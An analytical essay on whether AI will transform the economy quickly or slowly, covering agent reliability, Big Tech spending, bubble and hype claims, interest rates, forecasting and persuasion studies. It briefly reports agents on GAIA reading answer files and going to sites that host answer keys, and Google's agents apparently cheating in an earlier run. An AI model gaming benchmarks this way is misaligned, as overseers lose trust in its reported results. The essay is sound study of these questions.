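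Kapoor and Narayanan have an interest in the result, because it supports their explanation of why AI is changing the economy slowly. But they and their colleagues took the sensible precautions of publishing the code and choosing the measures before they ran the experiments. Outsiders then found a mistake in the formula for consistent outcomes. It gave a score of zero to every task on which the five runs did not all agree, which made the agents look less consistent than they were. The researchers corrected the formula and thanked the four people who had pointed out the mistake. Their main finding still held after the correction.

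They also found that agents could access the answers to GAIA. Each task's file also contained the correct answer, and the agents had access to the folder. Some file paths revealed the benchmark's name. In many cases, an agent went straight to a website that hosts a copy of the answers. The researchers have closed these routes.

A more serious limitation is that Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness for each benchmark. People who blame low scores on poor elicitation can also blame it for the unreliability, and say that products such as Claude Code would be more reliable. The objection is fair and easy to test, and the team plans to try such products next.

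### When "not reliable enough" is a claim that can fail

Anyone can truthfully call an imperfect system "not reliable enough" if they can choose the standard afterwards. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan avoid this problem by giving a specific standard in *New Paper*, their post about the results. They think agents doing high-stakes work without supervision need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable errors stop mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to get there. They concede that agents would be fully reliable in about three years if the recent trend continued in a straight line, but they don't expect this because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

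That expectation is compatible with very fast progress. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of work, cutting its failure rate to a tenth makes its time horizon ten times as long. At Greenblatt's estimate for 2025, a doubling every 135 days, horizons grow tenfold in about 15 months. An agent that now completes 90% of some set of tasks would then complete 99% of them in 15 months, 99.9% in two and a half years and 99.999% in about five years. Each step would be as hard as the last, as Rabanser and colleagues expect, and the agent would still pass their threshold by the early 2030s. The disagreement is about how long each step takes. The doubling time used here comes from tidy software tasks, and the results on GAIA suggest that reliability in more open-ended work is improving much more slowly.

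The threshold is precise enough to test, but not with these benchmarks. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, testers need about 3,000 runs without a failure. For less than once in 100,000, they need about 300,000. Five runs of GAIA's 165 tasks give only 825. The answer keys would also have to be almost perfect, but 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench contained errors, so Rabanser and colleagues could use only 26. Companies that already use agents could provide better evidence if they were willing to publish how often the agents fail.

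The standard should also depend on who checks the work. Programmers can read an AI assistant's suggestion before using it, and Rabanser and colleagues think this is why coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes. If an agent issues refunds on its own, nobody catches an error before the money has gone. In Epoch AI's mathematics test, Astra proved one of the Erdős problems in only one of three attempts. That success rate would be unacceptable for an airline agent, but Lean automatically rejects every faulty proof, so a failed attempt only wastes money. If each attempt independently has a one-in-three chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 87%.

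If unreliability is what holds AI back, AI should spread quickly where its work is easy to check and slowly where mistakes do serious harm and nobody reviews the work. If firms in both kinds of work adopt it at the same pace, something else is probably holding it back. If airlines start letting agents with a 99% success rate issue refunds unsupervised, and keep doing so, then a 99.9% requirement was too strict for that job. The error rate of the employees who do the job now also matters, since an employer has no reason to demand 99.9% from an agent if the staff manage 98%.

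Easy checking also matters for the rapid-transformation view. AI researchers can often test an idea by running code or a small experiment, so agents might speed up their research long before anyone could trust the same agents to book a flight. Unreliability is therefore a better argument against the forecast that AI will soon replace most office workers than against the claim that it will automate AI research. It still counts somewhat against the second claim, because researchers discover some mistakes only after an expensive training run.

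Both author teams think agents may still botch flight bookings in 2029. In the joint article, the *AI 2027* team predicts that somebody will fix these flaws, plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it will take much longer. If such errors are still common in 2036, the *AI 2027* team will have been wrong about something it considered probable.

People who say AI is not reliable enough sometimes raise the standard, which can be legitimate. A firm may accept 95% accuracy from an agent that drafts refunds for an employee to approve, and reasonably ask for 99.9% before the agent can send the money itself, because the job has changed. But suppose a sceptic said in 2024 that agents would be ready to draft refunds once they got 95% of them right, and now that they do, asks for 99%. Neither the job nor the cost of a mistake has changed. If the sceptic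 has learned something new about the job, they should be able to say what it was. Otherwise, they should count the original prediction as a failure.

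## Spending and company claims: informed expectation, bubble or hype?

People on both sides also cite company spending as evidence. In April 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend up to $725 billion on capital expenditure for the year, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. Most of this pays for data centres and chips. Someone who expects a rapid transformation may argue that executives see unreleased models and customers' orders, and would not spend so much unless they knew what was coming. Others commonly reply that the spending is a bubble and that the companies' statements are hype.

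### What the companies spend and earn

The total has hardly moved since April. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the four companies' combined plans at $720–740 billion in October. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts this year's spending at nearly three times the level of two years ago. A company can revise its plan without changing its mind. Meta raised its plan in April partly because component prices had risen, and Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

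Revenue is harder to establish. Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026, before it sold shares on Nasdaq. American rules require an audit of the annual accounts in a prospectus, but usually not of figures for part of a year. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from unnamed people or from documents it showed investors.

The Anthropic figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* and Moran's (2026) *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. The OpenAI figures come from Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

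| Figure | Amount | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Capex of the four companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | The companies' own plans |
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Prospectus, full-year accounts |
| Anthropic's revenue, January–September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Updated prospectus, part-year figures |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of September 2026 | about $50 billion | Investor documents, via the Financial Times |
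| OpenAI's revenue, July–September 2026 | $10 billion | An unnamed person |
| OpenAI's operating loss, July–September 2026 | $10.9 billion | An unnamed source |

Annualised revenue, usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve, can mislead. In late September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explained that the earlier figure was an attempt to count revenue the way Anthropic does. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud company, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's cut as a cost. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales.

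The difference matters because cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*. Anthropic's revenue for those six months was $16.3 billion. Its fees to partners, which were tiny a year earlier, rose by about $2.7 billion, so its revenue might be about a sixth lower by OpenAI's method. But both companies are growing very fast by any method. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of a year earlier, and OpenAI's third-quarter revenue nearly tripled.

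### From spending to the future in two steps

The argument from spending has two links. Heavy spending has to show what executives expect, and what they expect has to track what will happen. Some invented probabilities show how much evidence gets through both:

- Executives with high expectations of AI spend heavily with a probability of 0.8. Without high expectations, the probability is 0.4.
- If transformation is coming, executives have high expectations with a probability of 0.7. If it isn't, the probability is 0.5.

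If transformation is coming, the probability of heavy spending is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. If it isn't, the probability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60. The likelihood ratio is 0.68/0.60, or about 1.13, so someone who gave transformation a 30% chance should now give it 33%.

Strengthening one link helps only so much, because the ratio for the whole argument can't exceed the ratio for either link (assuming the future affects spending only through what executives expect). Even if executives always spent heavily when they had high expectations and never otherwise, the ratio would be only 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. So anyone arguing from spending has to show both that executives sincerely believe in AI and that such beliefs tend to be right.

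The first link is weak partly because the companies are rivals. 劉's *拆解科技巨頭最新財報*, a Chinese-language review of the spring results, reports that the companies think investing too little is more dangerous than investing too much. Google has a particular reason to worry. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 17% to 12% in one quarter as users turned to AI answers. A company in that position may spend heavily to protect its existing business, even if it expects AI to make that business less profitable.

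A small chance of an enormous prize can also justify a large bet. A 5% chance of $3 trillion is worth $150 billion on average, so a company could justify spending $100 billion on it even if its executives expected to lose 19 times out of 20. Forrester analyst Lee Sustar gave this kind of explanation in April, saying that the companies kept betting because the payoff from leading in AI seemed so high. Mark Zuckerberg admitted the same week that Meta had no "very precise plan" for how each of its AI products would grow. That fits a bet on a large payoff better than it fits spending based on a detailed forecast.

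Executives may also have high expectations for ordinary cloud sales. Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue more than doubled in a year, to $30.7 billion. A company with sales like that has good reason to build data centres whether or not AI ever automates AI research.

Herding weakens the second link. Executives read the same forecasts, recruit from the same laboratories and watch one another's budgets, so they can all make the same mistake. If each company's spending had a likelihood ratio of 1.13, the combined ratio for the four companies would be about 1.65 if they had judged independently, but still 1.13 if three of them had copied the fourth.

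The companies do know things that outsiders don't. In April, Google had more than $460 billion of contracted work that it had not yet recorded as revenue. Such orders are evidence about demand for computing over the next few years, but much weaker evidence about what automated researchers could do in 2030, which Google's customers don't know either.

### The evidence for a bubble

In a bubble, people pay more for something than its later returns justify, often because they see others buying. The best evidence of an AI bubble is that the large technology companies have begun to spend more than they take in. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated. Only Microsoft covered its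 own spending. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon was minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter, down from $36.4 billion a year earlier.

They make up the difference from reserves, debt and new shares. Borrowing to build leaves less room for error, though it isn't by itself a sign of a bubble. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* reports that the ratings firm S&P has downgraded Oracle to one notch above junk. Some of the borrowing also goes through companies other than the one that needs the chips. In one deal, a company set up for the purpose borrowed $35 billion to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic, and the chipmaker Broadcom backed most of the debt.

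Anthropic also has $518 billion in obligations for cloud services, computing and infrastructure, according to Reuters in Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. A New York Times tally that includes conditional deals comes to as much as $807 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Anthropic must make many of these payments even if it doesn't use the capacity. Spread evenly over ten years, $518 billion would be about $52 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate, so the payments would take about three quarters of its revenue if revenue stayed at that rate.

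Early in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if a company buys computing capacity for tenfold revenue growth in a year, but revenue grows only fivefold, "then you go bankrupt". Anthropic's revenue grew by more than 140% in the second quarter and by about 47% in the third. Four quarters at 47% would multiply revenue by about 4.7, slightly less than the fivefold growth in his example. Anthropic isn't about to go bankrupt, because it held $131.7 billion at the end of June and raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares in November. But anyone who thinks the spending is safe has to assume either that growth will speed up again or that Anthropic did not plan on tenfold growth.

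Some of the demand also comes from companies that finance one another. Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033. Critics call such deals circular. The demand is still real if Anthropic's customers end up paying for it. But Google's growing cloud business and Anthropic's growing need for computing are partly the same evidence, so treating them as independent would count some of the demand twice.

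Share prices are limited evidence on whether AI is a bubble. The research firm New Constructs valued Anthropic at $150 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*, while investors valued it at around $2 trillion on its first day of trading. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed 17% above their initial price on a day when American indexes reached seven-month lows. We would expect eager buyers in a bubble too, so the rise does not rule one out, although supporters may see it as evidence against one.

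### Railways and the dot-com boom

Even if AI investment is a bubble, AI may still transform the world, because investors can pay too much for a technology that works. During the Railway Mania of the 1840s, British investors put large sums into new lines. Railway shares peaked in 1845 and had lost more than half their value by 1850, but the companies built thousands of miles of track, and railways changed where people lived and how firms traded.

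The dot-com boom ended in a similar way. The Nasdaq index fell by more than three quarters between March 2000 and October 2002, and many internet companies disappeared. But people kept using the internet more each year, and the faster American productivity growth that began in 1995 continued through the crash until 2004.

A crash in AI shares would therefore not refute the rapid-transformation view. It would count against the early dates more than the core claim, because the AI Futures Project's forecasts depend on AI companies quickly adding computing power and staff, which would be harder to pay for after a crash. Railways and the internet are also poor models for a transformation within a few years. Both survived their crashes, but their largest effects took decades, as the normal-technology view would lead us to expect.

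Ten good years for investors would not refute the normal-technology view either, since a technology that spreads gradually can still repay the people who finance it. For example, someone might give a crash by 2029 a probability of 0.5 under the normal-technology view and 0.4 under the rival view. A crash would then favour the normal-technology view by 1.25 to 1, and no crash would favour the rival view by 1.2 to 1, so either outcome would be weak evidence.

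The claim that AI spending is a bubble can weaken the case for treating that spending as evidence of transformation, but it gives almost no reason to think that transformation isn't coming. People who make the claim also need to keep track of their predictions. Anyone who said in 2024 that the spending would collapse within two years was wrong, even if it collapses in 2027.

### The argument from interest rates

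Bond prices are another guide to what people with money at stake expect, and holders of the normal-technology view can cite them. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years. (EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect the available information.)

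Their argument starts from why people save. Those who expect to be far richer later have less reason to put money aside now, and those who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason at all. In either case people would save less and borrow more, which would push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. A simple textbook version is

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how impatient people are, *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is the growth of consumption and *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With *ρ* at 1%, no risk of extinction, *γ* at 1 and growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. If everybody expected growth of 20%, it would be 21%. Long-term real rates in early 2023 were nowhere near that high.

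Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used bonds rather than shares because very fast growth might raise or lower share prices. It would increase companies' profits, but it would also raise interest rates, which would make future profits worth less today.

One good reply is that long-term rates react only weakly to a future that investors consider possible but unlikely. Suppose investors see a one-in-five chance of 20% annual growth for the next thirty years, and otherwise expect 2%. An extra dollar would be worth almost nothing to them if growth reached 20%, so a thirty-year bond would sell for about a fifth less today. Spread over thirty years, that discount raises the real interest rate by only about 0.7 percentage points, from 3% to about 3.7%. At even odds, the rate would be about 5.3%. Low long-term rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't expect a rapid transformation, though they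 may still consider one possible.

People who expected AI might also save more, which would hold interest rates down. For example, they might fear for their jobs and want to own a share of the companies that would replace them. The reply that markets are wrong is less convincing without an explanation of why so few people with money have bet on very fast growth. Nobody could collect on a bet that everyone will die, but a trader who foresaw very fast growth could profit years before it arrived, as soon as other investors began to agree.

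Rates can also rise for other reasons. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* mentions rising bond yields in the autumn of 2026. Technology companies were borrowing heavily at the time and investors were worried about inflation, either of which could have raised yields, though a believer in rapid transformation might take the rise as a sign that markets now expect it too. Using yields on inflation-protected bonds would remove the effect of expected inflation but not that of heavy borrowing.

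Both sides should judge executives and investors by the same standard. Someone who treats capital spending as informed expectation but dismisses the bond market has to explain why executives know better, perhaps because they have access to unreleased models. Someone who trusts the bond market but calls the stock market a bubble has to explain why investors would be right about bonds and wrong about stocks, since many of the same institutions buy both.

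### When the charge is hype

Calling a company's statement hype means saying that the company would have made it whether or not it was true. The charge is often reasonable, because companies gain when people believe in AI. Figures for annualised revenue, for example, help to justify data centres and share prices. Anthropic's prospectus describes a bet that AI will transform the economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity and the internet did, and investors who agree will pay more for the shares. AI companies' interest in promoting AI is also a reason to discount their figures on how much of their research AI now does.

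How much to discount a company's claim depends on how much more likely the company is to make it when it is true than when it is false. If a company would announce a breakthrough 90% of the time when the result was as good as it sounded, and 60% of the time when it was much weaker, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If an independent tester would confirm a good result 90% of the time and a weak one 5% of the time, a confirmation has a ratio of 18. The company's interest makes its announcement much weaker evidence than the tester's confirmation, but still slight evidence that the result is good. The announcement would be evidence against the result only if the company were more likely to make such announcements when they were false.

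The discount should also depend on the consequences of making a false statement. A company can face lawsuits over wrong revenue figures in a prospectus, so these deserve more trust than a blog post or a number from unnamed sources. Predictions about the future economy don't deserve the same extra trust, because nobody can show that they're false when the shares go on sale. The 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus are partly there to protect the company against investors who might later complain that they weren't warned.

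A charge of exaggeration is most useful when it is specific. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, did this well with Google's operating-system claim, described earlier. Each of their doubts suggests a check:

- Google did not say how many attempts it took to write the long prompt. The prompt and its earlier drafts would show how much of the design came from people.
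- The agents appeared to cheat in an earlier run, so Google's team added safeguards and started again. A complete record of the runs would show how often people stepped in.
- Students often write small operating systems as coursework, and plenty of them are online. Comparing the agents' code with public code would help to show whether the agents had copied it.
- The software that coordinated the agents may have suited this one task. Google could give the same system a different large project.

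Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs, so outsiders could not run the first three checks. Rabanser and his colleagues credited Google for publishing the cost and the amount of text the agents had processed, 2.6 billion tokens. They also warned against dismissing all such demonstrations as hype.

The $916.92 covers the fees for using the model in the reported run. If an engineer had spent two weeks on the prompt at $100 an hour, that would have added $8,000. The agents might still have been a bargain, but the headline cost would have been nearly ten times as high.

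If Google published the code and a careful comparison found no copying, the critics would have to withdraw that doubt. "It is all hype" can't be tested this way, because the person who says it hasn't said what would be different if the claim were true. The distinction matters for OpenAI's $70 billion figure. A critic who said in September that it did not follow OpenAI's usual accounting would have been right, and the difference was $20 billion. But anyone who dismissed OpenAI's growth as all hype would have had to explain why its quarterly revenue had nearly tripled in a year.

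### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations can all be partly true. Executives may be right about demand, pay too much to meet it and exaggerate what they have built. But each explanation leads us to expect something different in the companies' accounts over the next few years.

| | Executives are well informed | The spending is a bubble | The claims are hype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins | Revenue grows faster than the cost of computing | Rivals with spare capacity cut prices, and losses continue | Published accounts show much lower margins than companies had suggested |
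| Renewals | Customers keep buying after their trial budgets run out | Customers cut back when money becomes tight | Customers leave once they have tested the product themselves |
| Utilisation | New data centres fill up at prices that cover their cost | Capacity stands idle or rents at a loss | Paid use is far below the use that companies advertise |
| Financing | Operations pay for a growing share of the building | Building depends more and more on debt, guarantees and suppliers' money | Lenders ask for better terms after independent figures appear |

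The two leading AI companies have very different margins. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs fell from 201% of revenue to 55% in a year. It made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, then lost $567 million in the third. Over the first nine months, its operating loss was about 4% of revenue. OpenAI lost about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, while cutting its prices aggressively. Anthropic's accounts are stronger evidence against a bubble than OpenAI's, but they don't yet include the cost of much of the capacity it has ordered. At the end of June, it had signed $321 billion of leases that had not begun.

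Anthropic also reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, so for every $100 its customers spent a year earlier, the same group now spends about $900. But this rate can be high even if many customers leave. If ten customers spent $10 each, nine left and the tenth now spends $900, the rate would also be 900%. Anthropic's case is clearly less extreme, since the number of customers bringing in at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900, but its five largest customers still account for about a quarter of its revenue. The share of customers who left, and their reasons for leaving, would be more informative than the average.

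PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July, and none planned to cut their AI budget. That makes a sudden loss of demand less likely in the near future. It doesn't show that these companies are getting their money's worth, and the surveys discussed earlier found that few firms could attribute much profit to AI.

Data on how heavily data centres are used would be more direct evidence than any of this, but outsiders have little of it. Google says demand for its data centres exceeds what it can supply, but it wants investors to finance more of them. Independent figures on the price of renting a chip would help. If that price fell much faster than the chip's age could explain, while companies kept opening new data centres, there would probably be too much capacity.

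Financing currently gives the bubble explanation its best support, and it may soon provide a test with a deadline. In November 2026, 52% of fund managers in a Bank of America survey expected at least one of the largest AI spenders to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Such a cut would be evidence that executives expect less of AI if the reason were unsold capacity, but not if it were late chips or cheaper components.

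## Hold each side to what it said would change its mind

After a surprise, a clever supporter of almost any view can find an auxiliary hypothesis to blame. This is harder for someone who said, before seeing the result, what would change their mind. Readers can look up what that person agreed to instead of guessing how much the result should count against the view.

When someone says what would change their mind, they imply a likelihood ratio. Suppose someone is 80% confident in the normal-technology view and says that a certain event would be very strong evidence against it. They might mean that the event has a 5% chance of happening by the end of next year if their view is right, and a 50% chance if the rival view is right. If it happens, their confidence should drop to 29%. If it hasn't happened by then, their confidence should rise to 88%, so they also stand to gain from naming the event.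 That gain depends on setting a deadline, because without one nobody can tell when the event has failed to happen.

People can also name conditions that don't test their view. A promise to reconsider if AI cures every disease by next summer is useless, because the other side doesn't expect that either. The event has to be reasonably likely if the rival view is right.

### Testing a whole worldview

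Narayanan named several conditions that would change his mind in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation in Asterisk with Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy. The title refers to Narayanan's claim that AI has to learn much of its work inside real organisations, where data is slow to collect and mistakes are expensive.

Forecasters usually prefer questions with a clear yes or no answer, such as whether a model will reach a certain score by a certain date. Narayanan thinks such questions are too narrow to test a claim like his. He would rather have each side describe its worldview and list the indicators and predictions that follow from it. People would then gather the data and use their judgement to decide which worldview fits it better.

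The proposal suits this dispute because hardly any single observation separates the two views well, but several weak indicators can together. Five independent indicators that each favour one view by only 1.5 to 1 would jointly favour it by about 7.6 to 1. However, if the judges decide afterwards which indicators matter most, they bring back the freedom that stating conditions in advance was supposed to remove. Fixing the list and the weights at the start, and letting each side choose some of the judges, can prevent most of this.

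The early-2025 post *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* comes close to such a test. It lists signs of a fast path to AGI, which it defines as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. Its author expected that if AI was on that path, there would be major progress on many of the signs in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026.

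Some signs have clearly appeared, as spending on data centres has kept multiplying and models have become far better at mathematics and programming. The author also expected AI to make fewer silly mistakes as its reasoning improved, but Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in reliability. Another sign was at least one fundamentally new technique a year, preferably one that lets models keep learning, which Patel thought was still missing at the end of 2025. The post didn't say how much weight to give each sign. A judge who weighted them equally might call this a draw, while one who cared mostly about learning on the job would conclude that the fast path had failed, and both could claim to be applying the post correctly.

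### What Narayanan agreed would count against him

In the conversation with Cotra, Narayanan accepted that any of these observations would count against his view:

- AI that has trained mostly on games and other simulations generalises well to open-ended tasks.
- Somebody develops a real-world skill, such as driving or planning a wedding, mostly in a laboratory.
- A small engineering team builds an agent that is reliable enough to do someone's shopping, even if it is too slow and costly to sell. He called this "super convincing", because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long.
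- By 2025 or 2026, a general-purpose assistant can send emails and book flights well enough, without special preparation, that people want to use it.
- Evidence from inside AI companies shows that they are rapidly deferring to AI in very broad areas. AI leads teams there, makes purchasing decisions and moves large sums of money.

These are good conditions because Cotra suggested most of them and thought they might well happen. The joint article with the *AI 2027* team later added another, strong AGI within a decade. But the original conditions are vague. Only the one about the assistant had a date, and "reliable enough" had no number. If a team built an agent that got 98% of its shopping orders right, Cotra could say it met the condition while Narayanan said it fell short, and both claims would fit what was said in the conversation.

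### Has Anthropic handed its research to Claude?

There is now some evidence on deference inside AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how far Claude had taken over the company's AI research. On this index, the share that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI development.

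The two findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole would take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. AI would have to do half the work to double the speed this way. So the 26% figure could be accurate even without a twofold acceleration, but it doesn't show that a loop of self-improvement has begun.

The rise in Claude's share was rapid, as the condition required, but it was not broad, because the index covers research and leaves out purchasing and money. Leading a project under supervision is also weaker than deference, which would mean that people mostly accept what Claude decides. Anthropic could measure deference by reporting how often supervisors overrule Claude. Cotra had also imagined deep transparency, with productivity experiments, logs and staff surveys, whereas the index is a company's account of itself.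 The condition is partly met, so Narayanan has reason to be less confident than he was in 2025, but by his own terms he hasn't lost the argument.

He could point to his earlier prediction in the same conversation that the impact on the rest of the world would be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies". Taken literally, that contradicts the condition. But his answer to Cotra's scenario came later and was more specific, so it is fair to hold him to it. He said such evidence would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed. In the guide to their thesis in AI as Normal Technology, he and Kapoor also accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale.

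Suppose Claude's share reached 80%, supervisors rarely overruled it, and it also ran budgets and purchasing. Narayanan could still say that the rest of the world will change slowly, but he would first have to explain what was wrong with his answer to Cotra.

### Can AI forecast better than trained people?

The boldest prediction in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams, and especially if those teams have simple automated tools. They argue that events are partly random, so some error is unavoidable, and they think skilled people are already close to that limit. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

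The AI Futures Project replied that it saw no reason for the limit to lie at the human level. Better methods have surpassed each earlier supposed limit. Someone looking for the limit in 1980 would have pointed to professional pundits, in 2010 to individual "superforecasters" (the people with the best forecasting records), and in 2020 to teams of them.

AI forecasting improved quickly in 2026. In February Metaculus (2026), which runs a forecasting website and tournaments, said its professional forecasters still beat AI. It projected that AI could pass the website's wider community by April and the professionals by mid-2027. A Metaculus tournament that began in January compared 173 bots with professionals on 297 questions, and the professionals did better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that by May the standard models were approaching the community's accuracy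 but had not reached it. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on its own benchmark.

Then, on 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Metaculus forecasters had given a bot a 15% chance of winning that cup.

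The win is weaker evidence than it sounds. A cup has only about 50 questions, so luck matters a lot. An AI from the start-up Preseen came third in the spring, but the firm missed the top five in the summer. The chance that some AI wins is also higher than the chance that any particular AI does. If 30 AIs and 70 people of equal skill entered a cup, one of the AIs would win 30% of the time. Telling the Future, a newsletter whose author has worked with Preseen, compares these placings to exhibition results.

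Trading profits are even harder to interpret. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. As Astral Codex Ten points out, an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week, so it could earn far more than a person with equally good judgement.

Tests on old questions have their own problems, because the answers can leak. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* describes one such test with 177 questions. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better. The model scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952, but the researchers had applied a statistical correction only to the model's probabilities. Without that correction, the model scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd.

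On this evidence, AI has roughly caught up with trained forecasters on ordinary questions but has not clearly passed them, so the prediction stands for now. It may hold for longer on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AIs did significantly worse on these about a year earlier, and that experts think AIs still trail the best human forecasters.

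The next year or two will be more informative. If people are near the limit of forecasting skill, AI should level off about where it is now. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks we should have a decisive answer within two years. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, he puts the odds at 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond the best humans.

The same post has a rough scale, partly guesswork, on which GPT-4 scores 0, the best specialised AIs 30, professionals 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster 100. Using three analogies, Alexander estimates that the best possible AI would score between 56 and 85. Even a lead that large would have a modest effect on a forecast. If a prediction market stood at 50% for an event that is going to happen, an AI at 56 would on average forecast 54%, and one at 85 would forecast 62%. "Meaningfully outperform" therefore needs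 a number, and Narayanan and Kapoor didn't give one.

Daniel Reeves doubts that forecasting is a good test. He co-wrote a study which found that prediction markets barely beat simple statistical models at predicting American football, baseball and film revenue. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting but wildly better at most other things. He compares this to predicting that AI won't beat people at Candy Land, a children's game of pure luck. Alexander answers that leagues deliberately keep sport unpredictable. In the sports data, markets improved on a 50% guess by 0.04 Brier points, compared with 0.13 for Metaculus's professional forecasters on mostly geopolitical questions.

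Reeves expects AI to transform the world and also expects this prediction to come roughly true. If many people on the rapid-transformation side agree with him, its success will be weak evidence for the normal-technology view. Its failure would be stronger evidence, but only against the claim that people are near the limit in such tasks, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about superintelligence. It would barely affect their explanation of slow economic change, and they treat the two sets of arguments as largely separate in their guide.

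### Can AI talk people into things better than experts can?

The evidence against the prediction about persuasion is stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again.

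The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the first two experiments, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI average.

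The advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in their guide that forecasting is unlike chess because raw computation doesn't give AI a decisive advantage in speed, but speed appears to have been decisive in text-based persuasion.

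The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed many of the participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

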